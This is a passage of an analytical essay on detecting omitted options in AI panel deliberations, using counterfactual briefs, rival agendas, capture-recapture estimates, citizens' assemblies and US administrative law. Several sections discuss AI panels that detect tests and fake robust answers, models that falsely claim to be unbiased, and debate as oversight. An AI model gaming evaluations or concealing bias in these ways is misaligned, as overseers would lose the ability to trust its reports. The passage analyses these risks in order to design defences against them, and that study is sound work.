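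Any given pair of elements will also be missing together from about a hundred runs, enough to show that dropping both the phrase and the premise moves the date a long way. Any given set of five will be missing from only about a dozen runs, so the inspectors could still overlook a conclusion with five independent supports. Some of the random briefs will also be documents that no secretariat would write, and a panel's response to them may not matter much.

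### What a change in the answer proves

A conclusion that depends on a premise may be sound. A doctor who would otherwise prescribe penicillin will prescribe something else after learning that the patient is allergic to it. The 37-point difference shows that the panel relied on the premise about waiting, but not that the premise is false. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise note that some of the influences their program detects may be legitimate reasons that the model didn't mention.

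The test is still useful because it helps the inspectors decide which premises to check. If the brief has twenty premises and the assembly can have experts examine only three, it should pick doubtful ones that the conclusion depends on. Astronomers could then tell it whether fifty more years of observation would probably teach people anything. If the assembly can't settle the question, it can at least revise the summary to say that the conclusion depends on the answer.

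Stability across altered briefs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because those runs can all miss the same option, just as plain reruns can. If no panel member thinks of sending probes first and no tester suggests it, the option will be absent from every run.

The shared element may also be in the models themselves, in which case editing the brief won't remove it. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' own values influence the information they give. These values include a preference for morally good outcomes and for the company that developed the model. On one estimation task, Claude models claimed in their reasoning to be unbiased when they were not, while Qwen models explained how their values had affected the answer.

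Inspectors can also change the panel, running the original brief with models from a different developer or with a group of people. If the new panel reaches a different conclusion, the difference is worth investigating. If it agrees, inspectors can rule out faults peculiar to the first panel, but not faults that both panels share.

### Panels that recognise a test

Counterfactual prompting assumes that a panel behaves the same in a test as when the result counts. A capable AI system may notice that a brief looks like a test and adjust its answer. When testing Astra, OpenAI looks for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take the model's awareness of evaluations into account.

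Inspectors can make tests harder to recognise by giving every version of the brief the same format and length, and by avoiding premises so strange that only a tester would write them. The assembly can also run the panel on the original brief a hundred times and then choose the official run by lot, so that any of those runs could become the official one.

Using both kinds of test also makes faking harder. A panel that wanted its conclusion to look robust could recommend fifty years every time, but it would then fail the tests in which the answer should change. To pass those too, the panel would have to work out from a single brief whether someone had altered that brief and how a fair panel would respond.

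That is an obstacle, but a system that knows the subject well might overcome it. If the assembly has already published its brief, the panel could find every change by comparing the version it was given with the published one. The inspectors would do better to test before publication, when only the secretariat knows which version is the original.

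## Rival agendas and estimating what is missing

Inspectors who run out of ideas for counterfactual prompts can get more by asking several parties to each write a brief, or rival agenda, on the same problem without seeing the others'. An item that appears in only one brief may be an omission from the rest. The overlap between the briefs also gives a rough estimate of how much they all missed, provided the parties don't all think alike.

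### Three briefs for one problem

Suppose the assembly asks the secretariat, a group of small states, and a society of astrobiologists what, if anything, it should do about travel to other stars. The procedure has five steps.

1. Each party writes a brief and a list of the considerations it thinks relevant, and hands in both before seeing anyone else's.
2. A separate panel deliberates from each brief, enough times to show how often it reaches each conclusion.
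3. The inspectors compare the questions, options, premises, evidence and conclusions.
4. For each item it left out, each party says whether it considered the item and rejected it or never thought of it.
5. The inspectors add the missing items to the other briefs, one at a time, and run the panels again.

The first three steps might produce something like this.

| Author | Question | Options | Panel's conclusion |
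|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | How soon should humanity settle other star systems? | 25, 50, 100 or 200 years | Within fifty years |
| Small states | Who may authorise people to leave for good? | The assembly, every member state or a worldwide referendum | Every member state |
| Astrobiologists | What should humanity send to other stars in the next hundred years? | Nothing, probes or settlers | Probes |

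It matters that each side writes its brief separately. If the small states had read the secretariat's brief before writing their own, they might have only argued for a later date and never asked who has the authority to decide.

The conclusions answer different questions, so the inspectors can't just count them. But they can add "send only probes for the next hundred years" to the secretariat's shortlist. If the panel switches to probes, the shortlist had omitted an option the panel would have chosen. If the panel still chooses fifty years, another part of the brief may be the reason. For example, a panel that has to assume waiting yields no knowledge will see little point in probes, so the inspectors should also test the option without that premise.

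Agreement is informative too. If parties with different goals write separate briefs and their panels all recommend fifty years, this is better evidence than the same result from twenty reruns of one brief, because every rerun has that brief's omissions.

### Why opponents reveal what one party would hide

A secretariat that writes the only brief can leave out unwelcome studies, and readers are seldom suspicious enough of omissions. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition solves this problem between parties who can supply evidence that the decision-maker can verify. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition. For one who is neither, competition isn't generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

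Suppose one party wants the earliest possible departure and another wants the latest. Both have all the evidence, and the assembly takes whatever file it gets at face value. With the complete file, it would choose 100 years. Either party can secure that date by disclosing everything, and any other date would be worse for one of them, so the result is 100 years even though the assembly never suspects anyone of hiding anything.

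Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) generalised this line of work in *Competition in Persuasion*. In their restatement of the earlier result, the full truth comes out if, whatever it is, at least one party wants people to know it. Two parties can disagree fiercely without meeting this condition. If one favours leaving in 25 years and the other in 100, neither gains by submitting a study that shows settlement would be a disaster at any date. The assembly also needs a party that would want people to know if settlement should never happen.

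Gentzkow and Kamenica find that competition can increase or reduce how much parties reveal. Competing parties are certain to reveal at least as much as they would by colluding, whatever their interests, only if each can increase what the assembly learns without the others' help. This condition can fail when parties hold different parts of the evidence. Suppose the secretariat has accident reports that identify each ship by a code number, and the shipbuilders have the list matching the numbers to designs. Neither document is useful alone. If each party expects the other to withhold its document, neither gains by disclosing its own, even if both would be better off disclosing them together. The assembly should therefore give every party the same access to evidence before asking for briefs.

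Some laboratory evidence supports the basic idea. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other, revealed more in total than a single sender did.

These models are about parties that know something and might hide it. A party cannot disclose a consideration that has never occurred to it, however opposed the parties are. Rivals help with that problem only if they notice different things or make one another think harder.

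### Dissent in human groups

Psychologists have studied whether disagreement helps groups use what their members know. Many of the experiments use a hidden profile, a problem in which the facts everyone has favour the wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts held by individual members. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that in the original 1985 experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were spread among the members.

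Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. When all three members of a hidden-profile group initially favoured the same wrong candidate, only 2 of 28 groups chose the right one. When members disagreed but none favoured the right candidate, 12 of 46 groups chose correctly. When members disagreed and one favoured the right candidate, 26 of 42 did.

A rival can therefore help even when it is wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54%. Groups with one dissenter chose correctly as often as groups in which all three members disagreed.

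A person or system that only asks questions may have a similar effect. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups with a language model as facilitator chose the correct candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without one. The table puts these results on one scale, Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two percentages. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

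| Change | Correct without it | Correct with it | Cohen's *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, but nobody favours the right candidate | 7% | 26% | 0.53 |
| Someone in a divided group favours the right candidate | 26% | 62% | 0.74 |
| AI facilitation | 33% | 57% | 0.49 |

These effects are substantial, but the right candidate was on every group's list. The experiments show that dissent helps people use information somebody already has, but not that it helps them think of a candidate who wasn't on the list.

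Organisations that lack natural dissent sometimes create it. In devil's advocacy, an assigned critic attacks the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, a second group builds a counterplan on opposing assumptions, and the two groups then debate. Dialectical inquiry is closer to a rival agenda, since a devil's advocate can attack a plan without ever proposing another question.

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviews 52 studies published since the management researcher Richard Mason introduced dialectical inquiry in 1969. Case studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry, but experiments favour devil's advocacy. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) reports that past research found both methods better than relying on an expert's plan without organised conflict.

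Studies conflict on whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy is better at bringing assumptions into the open, the most relevant measure for finding a bad premise. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the opposite in 25 groups, although the groups with devil's advocates took longer to produce their plans. It would be unwise to choose between the methods on this evidence.

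Results also differ on how well an appointed critic works. Roberto (2012), one of the researchers behind *Uncovering hidden profiles*, reports that groups with a devil's advocate did much better on a murder-mystery version of the task. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed research on techniques for intelligence analysts and found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. But Business Standard's *Book Extract* on contrarian teams concludes that an assigned critic helps a group far less than a member who really disagrees. A member who believes the plan is wrong has a reason to keep looking for problems after the objections are on record, when an assigned critic could stop.

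Software can also play devil's advocate, as a language model did in human groups in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025). A junior member reported feeling less alone in disagreeing, but participants described the model's effect on the decisions as subtle. This suggests that AI critics can support dissenters, a benefit that counting correct answers would miss. The administrators in Springdale, who expected to lose and kept quiet, might have spoken up if something else had raised the issue first.

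### Can an AI debater gain by raising an omission?

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which has argued better. In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. The system arguing for Alaska points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither fact was in the question, but each system had a reason to supply the one that helped its case.

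Models that write critiques don't always state the flaws they can detect. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to critique summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. But the researchers also found that even large models could have relevant knowledge about a flaw that they did not or could not express in a critique. Debate might close part of this gap by rewarding a system for stating such knowledge, but the reward won't help if the system can't express it.

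A debater also gains only from omissions that favour its own side. If one argues for fifty years and the other for a hundred, neither has a reason to mention the option of sending probes first, because it would defeat them both. Someone who fixes the two answers in advance can therefore keep a third out of the debate, however hard the debaters argue. This is another form of the economists' condition about opposed interests, and adding a debater who is free to defend any answer would help to meet it.

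Experimental results on missing evidence are encouraging. In a common test, the judge answers questions about a passage that only the debaters can read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains that debate can beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, because debaters bring the judge evidence from the passage. The advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise notes that without this information gap, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak model the question.

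This is disappointing for anyone who hoped debate would make judges better reasoners. It is more useful here, because readers of a deliberation record are like a judge who can't see the passage. But the debaters still need a source to quote. If they have only the secretariat's file, which contains nothing on irreversible harm, a debater who raises the subject has no study to cite.

More recent experiments have used judges who hold mistaken beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements, one true and one false, about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose correctly 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, so they were still wrong about two times in five. Consultancy produced no improvement.

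Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. An assembly that uses AI judges to compare rival briefs therefore can't assume that giving them both sides will make their verdicts more accurate.

Letting the side that spoke first reply can help a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model answered a problem, a second responded, and in some versions the first then replied. With that reply, a weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without it. A claim that a brief omitted something important may be wrong, so the brief's author should get a chance to answer it.

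Even a good judge can't settle every dispute this way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw so well that the opponent can only guess where it is. Omissions may pose the same problem, since a debater might reasonably suspect that a long argument leaves something out without being able to say what.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict still leaves debaters free to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. A debate between the secretariat's panel and a rival could therefore reach the right date while giving the assembly a slanted picture of everything else.

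### Estimating what everyone missed

Suppose the secretariat lists 40 considerations, the astrobiologists list 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The astrobiologists found 20 of the secretariat's 40, or half. If they also found half of everything else, their 50 considerations are half of the total, so the total is about 100. The two lists contain 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different considerations, so about 30 are missing from both.

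Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks. The general formula for lists of length *a* and *b* with *c* items in common is

estimated total = *ab*/*c*.

Subtracting the *a* + *b* − *c* items on the lists gives

estimated number missing = (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*.

The mathematician George Pólya used the same reasoning in 1976 to estimate how many errors two proofreaders had both missed. In the example, his formula gives (20 × 30)/20, which is again 30.

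Even when the method's assumptions hold, the estimate is rough. Its standard error is √(*ab*(*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*³), which is about 12 here, so the total could easily be anywhere from 76 to 124, and the number missing anywhere from 6 to 54.

The most important assumption is independence, meaning that a consideration on one party's list is no more likely than any other to be on the other party's list. Parties with similar training will tend to think of the same things. If their lists share 32 considerations instead of 20, the estimated total falls to 40 × 50/32 = 62.5. The lists contain 58 different considerations, so by this estimate fewer than 5 are missing. If the true total is still 100, 42 are missing. The standard error also falls, to about 3, so the estimate looks more precise even though it is further from the truth.

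Independence can fail even if the parties have nothing in common, because some considerations are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 50 obvious considerations, which each party lists with probability 0.8, and 50 obscure ones, which each lists with probability 0.1. On average, each party lists 45 and they share 50 × 0.8² + 50 × 0.1² = 32.5, so the estimated total is about 45²/32.5 ≈ 62, when the true total is 100. This is almost the same error as before, although neither party influenced the other. Considerations that no party could think of don't affect the estimate.

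Parties with opposed interests can cause the reverse error. If the secretariat lists mainly reasons to go and the small states list mainly reasons to wait, their lists will overlap little and the estimate will be too high. The opponents who are best at exposing hidden evidence are therefore a poor choice for estimating what is missing. The assembly could instead ask several parties from different backgrounds to each list the considerations on every side.

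Software engineers have used the method since at least the early 1990s, when Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used it to estimate how many faults remained after several reviewers had inspected a design separately. In 2000 Lionel Briand and colleagues concluded that with too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates could be far too low. Medical researchers have applied it to literature reviews by comparing the studies found by different searches. Spoor and colleagues proposed this in the *BMJ* in 1996 as a check on whether a search was complete.

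In both uses, people can later check how far off the estimates were, because programmers eventually discover many of the faults that inspectors missed and researchers come across studies that a search overlooked. Moral deliberation lacks this check, but the assembly could try the method on an old decision whose neglected considerations have since become obvious. This would work better with people than with AI systems, which have probably read what historians later wrote about the decision.

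Trivial items can make the count too high or too low. The table starts from the two lists above and adds 20 items irrelevant to the decision, such as the colour of the ships.

| Lists | Lengths | Shared | Estimated total | Estimated number missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 and 50 | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| Both parties add the same 20 trivial items | 60 and 70 | 40 | 105 | 15 |
| Each party adds 20 different trivial items | 60 and 70 | 20 | 210 | 100 |

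A secretariat that wanted its brief to look complete could therefore fill it with points that everyone is sure to mention. To prevent this, people who haven't seen the conclusions could remove trivial items before the count. They would also have to decide which items match. "Settlers might destroy alien microbes" and "contamination could ruin later research" could count as one consideration or two. If strict matching cut the overlap from 20 to 10, the estimated total would rise from 100 to 200.

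If parties with similar aims and backgrounds produce lists that barely overlap, they have probably missed a lot. A large overlap is only weak evidence that they have missed little. In either case, the formula does not identify the missing considerations, and one about irreversible harm could matter more than the other 29.

### Choosing and reconciling the rivals

Whoever invites the rivals can still steer the result. A secretariat that commissions briefs from two friendly institutes will have three briefs, counting its own, with much the same gaps. The Dutch military intelligence service has had a permanent devil's advocate since 2008. According to Claver's *The devil's advocate within Dutch military intelligence*, the post is independent and reports directly to the service's director. This protects it from the analysts it criticises, but not from the director. The assembly could let any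 delegation submit a brief, or draw lots if too many apply, though the choice of briefs would then depend on the assembly's rules about who may take part.

Someone also has to state the underlying problem. "What, if anything, should we do about travel to other stars?" assumes less than "How soon should we go?", but it still directs attention to interstellar travel. A party that thinks the money should go to problems on Earth has to be free to say so.

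The people who reconcile the results have even more influence, especially if they treat the briefs as votes. If the secretariat's allies write five of the seven briefs, a majority of the panels may well recommend fifty years. It is safer to use the briefs as a source of items to test. An option that appears in one brief then gets the same test as one that appears in all seven.

Having the panels discuss their differences until they agree is risky too. In some experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges deliberated in groups after a debate. When the judges were alike, a minority judge who was right gave up the correct answer more often than a minority judge who was wrong adopted it. The pattern reversed in diverse groups. The assembly should therefore see each panel's separate conclusion before any joint one.

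Using several AI systems doesn't guarantee diversity. Suppose each system misses a kind of consideration 30% of the time. If they miss it independently, three systems will all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if half of each system's misses come from a blind spot they share, all three will miss it just over 15% of the time. Adding more systems with the same blind spot would not bring this below 15%. Systems from different developers may share fewer blind spots, and briefs written by people would probably help more, particularly briefs by those who would have to live with the decision.

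Finally, inviting rivals can make a weak position look stronger than it is. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported that just over half of the articles they sampled from leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural explanations of global warming, long after most climate scientists had stopped regarding the two as equally plausible. An assembly could make the same mistake if it received three briefs of the same length, one of them by people who think the stars are painted on a dome. Testing items instead of counting briefs limits this effect. If the dome's supporters ask a question that nobody else thought of, the inspectors can test it on the other panels without giving the dome a third of the assembly's attention.

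## Rules about who sets the agenda

Somebody has to decide who may write a brief, which questions a panel takes up and when the list closes. Some government rules let randomly chosen citizens pick the topic, and others let judges send a decision back if officials ignored an important option. Designers of AI deliberations can learn from both.

### Assemblies with a fixed question

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, often about a hundred, chosen by lot to study a public question over several weekends and recommend policies. The government or parliament that commissions the assembly usually also writes its question, called the remit.

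In Ireland the government chooses an assembly's topic, and the Taoiseach (the prime minister) nominates the chair. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ni Shuilleabhain (2026) describes chairing the assembly on biodiversity loss, whose 99 members met in 2022 and 2023. She writes that the commissioning body then steps back, so members can consider the topic without influence from any government department. But the government has already chosen the topic by then. It later supported all but ten of the assembly's recommendations. The assembly may have persuaded the government, or the government may have picked a topic on which it expected to agree.

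*Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* (Demski, Cherry and colleagues, 2025) compares two assemblies that gave their members different amounts of freedom. Six parliamentary committees asked the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Expert advisers chose most of the evidence and wrote most of the options in advance. In France, after a planned carbon tax increase set off the Yellow Vest protests, the government negotiated its assembly's question with a civil society group. It asked 150 people how to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030 "in the spirit of social justice". These members could suggest speakers and topics, and wrote their own measures.

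The British design affected what the assembly recommended. The members who discussed travel had to rank three ready-made packages. Their votes split evenly between two, so the final report merged those and recommended cutting car use by 2% to 5% per decade. The third package had proposed 10%. Because members could only rank whole packages, nobody knows how many would have supported the 10% cut by itself.

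In their last session, members could add their own proposals. Two that called for net zero before 2050 did not win majority support, but the organisers had given members no evidence for an earlier date. Someone who read only the result could easily conclude that well-informed citizens had considered a faster target and rejected it.

The French members went further, proposing to regulate advertising heavily and to outlaw ecocide, the severe destruction of nature. Demski and colleagues think the more open process may explain this. That is plausible, but the French members were also keener on climate policy than the French public. The British organisers, unlike the French, had selected members partly by their attitude to climate change to avoid such an imbalance. The wording of the question also didn't fully determine what members discussed, since fairness became a major theme in Britain although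 the question never mentioned it.

French members also used their freedom to narrow the agenda. The organisers had scheduled a discussion of the carbon tax, which had started the protests, but dropped it after some members objected. Participants who control an agenda can keep an issue off it, just as a government can.

DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* advises against holding an assembly if the solution is already decided or if the organisers have a particular approach to advocate. The question "How soon should humanity settle other star systems?" would probably fail that test because it assumes that humanity should settle them. But the organisers apply the checklist to themselves, and if they think settlement is obviously right, they may not see their question as advocacy.

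### A council that chooses the topics

East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 77,000 people, has its own parliament, which in 2019 gave citizens the choice of topics for their assemblies. *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2020) describes the system. Officials draw a Citizens' Council of 24 people by lot from former assembly members. The council picks a topic and words the question, and a new assembly of 25 to 50 people deliberates on it. Originally, party groups and the government could each suggest up to three topics a year, and so could any two council members or any hundred residents. The topic has to fall within the region's powers unless the parliament's Bureau, in which the parties set the parliamentary agenda, allows an exception.

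In the first round, the public submitted 23 topics. *From citizens to parliamentarians, and back* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2022) reports that the council put 13 of them out for signatures and that only two, care and inclusive education, got enough. The other topics are on record, so a critic can at least see that people had raised the cost of living and transport, and ask why those topics went no further.

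The choice of experts then narrowed the agenda again. The first assembly had raised about eight issue areas by the end of its second day. A drafting group wrote recommendations under four themes, and Gebauer and colleagues report that issues without experts dropped out. Whoever invites the experts can therefore remove an issue that the members raised.

Published descriptions of East Belgium's system, the best-known of this kind, disagree about who controls an important part of the agenda. Niessen and Reuchamps say that the council suggests the experts and appoints the moderator. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) gives both jobs to the Permanent Secretary, a parliamentary employee. According to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, the assembly itself selects the experts and words the question. The practice may have changed over the years, or the secretary may be carrying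 out other people's decisions.

Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Ostbelgien Model* that the parliament abolished the hundred-signature threshold because public proposals rarely met it, and required at least one topic to come from its own Bureau. The council can choose from three proposals, according to the local broadcaster BRF, but party leaders write that shortlist. Velghe and colleagues see a benefit in getting citizens' advice before the parliament acts, and also a reason to watch how much control the parliament takes. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen*, residents of that German city vote online for their assembly's topic, also from a list prepared in advance.

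No study has compared East Belgium's recommendations with those the same people would have made on a topic chosen by the government. The assemblies have had practical effects, including a ban on smartphones in schools. But their topics have included care, housing and digital services, and Gebauer and colleagues say the process is not radical in any way. An agenda set by citizens may be fairer than one set by the government but not very different from it.

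### What judges can find in a record

American courts have long looked for omissions in records. When someone challenges a federal agency's decision, judges normally look only at the file the agency had when it decided. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court listed several grounds for striking down a decision, including that the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem".

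The case concerned a rule that new cars must have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Manufacturers planned to fit nearly all their cars with automatic belts that drivers could easily detach. The agency decided that the rule might therefore save few lives, and repealed it. The justices unanimously found that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags, an option its explanation for the repeal never discussed. The agency had to reconsider, and in 1984 the government issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection unless enough states made wearing seat belts compulsory.

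The justices could identify airbags as the missing option because the old rule had named them and the agency had earlier found that they worked. The case therefore resembles a deliberation record that mentions an option in one place but never compares it with the others. The Court also said that an agency need not consider every conceivable alternative.

Omissions from the whole file are harder to detect. In *Asarco v. EPA* (1980), a federal appeals court said that judges often can't tell whether an agency considered all the relevant factors without looking outside the record to identify them. Judges sometimes allow outside evidence for this purpose, but they mostly rely on challengers to tell them what is missing. State Farm, as an insurance company, had an obvious interest in raising the issue of airbags.

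Public comments let outsiders do this before the decision. An agency that proposes a regulation must normally publish it, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. Suppose the hospital committee that overlooked a third drug had published its brief, and the pharmacist had written in to suggest the drug but received no answer. Without her letter, an inspector could not have found the omission from the record. With it, even an inspector who knew nothing about medicine could see that a suggestion had gone unanswered and that something was wrong.

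In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court temporarily blocked a plan to reduce air pollution across 23 states because the agency had not properly answered comments about what would happen if some states dropped out. Four justices dissented, partly because they doubted that anyone had raised the point clearly enough. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), by contrast, opponents of new rules for Mexican trucks lost their argument that the agency had overlooked alternatives, because nobody had suggested those alternatives in the comments. The Court left an exception for flaws so obvious that nobody needs to point them out.

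### A purpose with one possible answer

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, goes further by requiring agencies to study alternatives. Before an agency approves a major project that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish a statement describing the project's effects and the alternatives to it, including doing nothing. From 1978, government-wide regulations also required agencies to explain briefly why they had eliminated any alternative from detailed study.

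An agency can weaken this duty by describing the project's purpose narrowly, because an alternative that wouldn't achieve the purpose isn't a reasonable one. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), an air freight company wanted to move its hub from Fort Wayne, Indiana, to Toledo, Ohio. The Federal Aviation Administration defined its purpose as helping to launch the cargo hub in Toledo, so the only options it studied in detail were approving the plan and doing nothing. A divided appeals court upheld this, but warned that an agency may not define its goals so narrowly that only one alternative could meet them, which would make the environmental study a formality, or so broadly that the number of alternatives becomes unmanageable.

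*Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997) had the opposite outcome. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply itself and a neighbouring district with water. The Corps defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it never studied separate sources. The court held that the real purpose was to supply the two places with water and that nothing required a single source. It remarked that contriving a narrow purpose is an obvious way to rule out competing alternatives.

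The secretariat's question about the stars works like the single reservoir. Sending only probes fails if the purpose is to settle other systems, but it is a natural option if the purpose is to decide what humanity should do about them. A judge who follows *Simmons* asks what the applicant needs and whether the stated purpose goes beyond it. Inspectors can usefully ask the same question, but they need to know something about the underlying problem to answer it.

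The Supreme Court weakened judicial review of these studies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah. An appeals court had rejected a 3,600-page environmental study because it included too little about the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The justices reversed without dissent and told judges to defer substantially to agencies about which effects and alternatives to study, and in how much depth, as long as those choices fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. Rulings like *Simmons* will probably become rarer as a result. The *State Farm* test still applies to the agency's final decision.

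The Court added that a flawed study need not invalidate an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently with a better one. This is close to the requirement that an omission would have mattered to the conclusion. Inspectors of an AI panel can test this by adding the missing item and running the panel again, whereas a judge has to guess what the agency would have done.

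Amendments in 2023 limited most environmental studies to 150 pages and two years, and wrote into the law that alternatives must meet the proposal's "purpose and need". In 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide regulations, including the duty to explain rejected alternatives, and left agencies to follow their own procedures. Several agencies no longer have to publish a draft study for comment, although the law still requires them to invite comments on alternatives when they announce a study. The main argument for these changes was that studies took too long. Full environmental studies completed between 2010 and 2018 had taken about four and a half years on average.

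### AI systems that run deliberations

Researchers have recently built several systems in which AI helps people deliberate or deliberates for them. Most give participants much more influence over the answer than over the question.

In ADEPT, described in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, AI personas debate a medical dilemma and vote. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents interviewed people and then represented them in a negotiation over a budget. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), people thought through a policy with a chatbot before discussing it in groups of three. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool with which students practise compromise by drafting policies and seeing how much support a model predicts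 among 90 people it has interviewed. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public website where agents deliberate on their users' behalf.

| System | Who supplies the question | Who writes the possible answers | What participants can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADEPT (Uehiro Oxford Institute) | The researcher | The researcher, who lists four policies | Their votes |
| Budget agents (Anthis and colleagues) | The researchers, who also fix four priorities | An AI policy writer | Each priority's share of the money |
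| Reflection chatbot (Li and colleagues) | The researchers, who assign one of three policies | Nobody, since the group only discusses the policy | Their own opinions |
| Agora (Ravi and colleagues) | The researchers, who set two topics | The participants | Their proposals, as often as they like |
| HABERMOLT (Low and colleagues) | Presumably whoever creates the deliberation | The agents | Their agents' opinions, rankings and proposals |

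ADEPT logs every prompt, reply and vote, so anyone can replay the debate. In the test case, on allocating scarce ventilators, replacing two of the six personas changed the arguments and alliances, but the same policy won four votes to two. This is reassuring about those two replacements, but it doesn't show how a fifth policy would have fared, because nobody could propose one. The system's developer acknowledges that some injustices may never come up if the panel lacks the right persona.

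People may not object to a fixed agenda. The 746 participants in the budget experiment generally considered the AI agents fair, although all the money had to go to the four listed priorities. On privacy, for example, participants could divide the money among consent, limits on surveillance, data minimisation and data ownership, but they could not fund a fifth idea. A high fairness rating is therefore weak evidence that the agenda was open. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that the chatbot improved the quality of discussion, but their measure covers qualities such as justification and respect, not whether the group had the right question.

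HABERMOLT comes closest to giving participants a right to add items, because an agent can write a new proposal when it judges that an important position is missing. But AI agents may not use such a right much. When HABERMOLT's agents wrote opinions without first interviewing their users on the topic, the opinions tended to be alike, and in one deliberation 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Anthis and colleagues first let agents draft any rules they liked for governing swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 of those deliberations ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

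### Logging the questions that lose

An AI deliberation could borrow a rule from the old environmental regulations and require the agenda-setter to publish every question submitted, with a reason for each rejection. If the small states had asked whether humanity should settle the stars at all, the secretariat would have had to write something like "the assembly has already decided this", and an inspector could then check whether the assembly had decided it.

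The secretariat could leave an awkward submission out of the log, so each submitter should get a dated receipt. It could also change a question's meaning by merging it into a similar one, so the log should keep the original wording. Even with these safeguards, the log can't include questions that nobody thought of. Delegations that expect to lose may also choose not to submit questions, although allowing anonymous submissions would help some of them.

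Reasons for rejecting a question are easy to write, perhaps too easy. An AI secretariat could reject 50,000 questions overnight with a plausible explanation for each, and no human would read them all. A random sample would show whether bad reasons were common but would almost certainly miss a single rejection that mattered, so anyone whose question is rejected should be able to appeal.

### A right to add items

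Requiring the secretariat to give a reason does little if it can always find one. A stronger rule would let some parties put a question or option on the agenda without the secretariat's permission. Open committees, which had this freedom, did well in Kormendi and Plott's experiment, but they had only five members and one evening's business.

The burden grows quickly with the number of people who can use the right. If the assembly has six weeks of panel time, three questions get two weeks each, while 300 get less than three and a half hours each. Running panels in parallel would help, but delegates would still have to read the results. East Belgium's parliament had planned far fewer assemblies than that, one to three a year, and still reduced the number to five per legislative term, about one a year, because staff and council members couldn't follow up several sets of recommendations at once.

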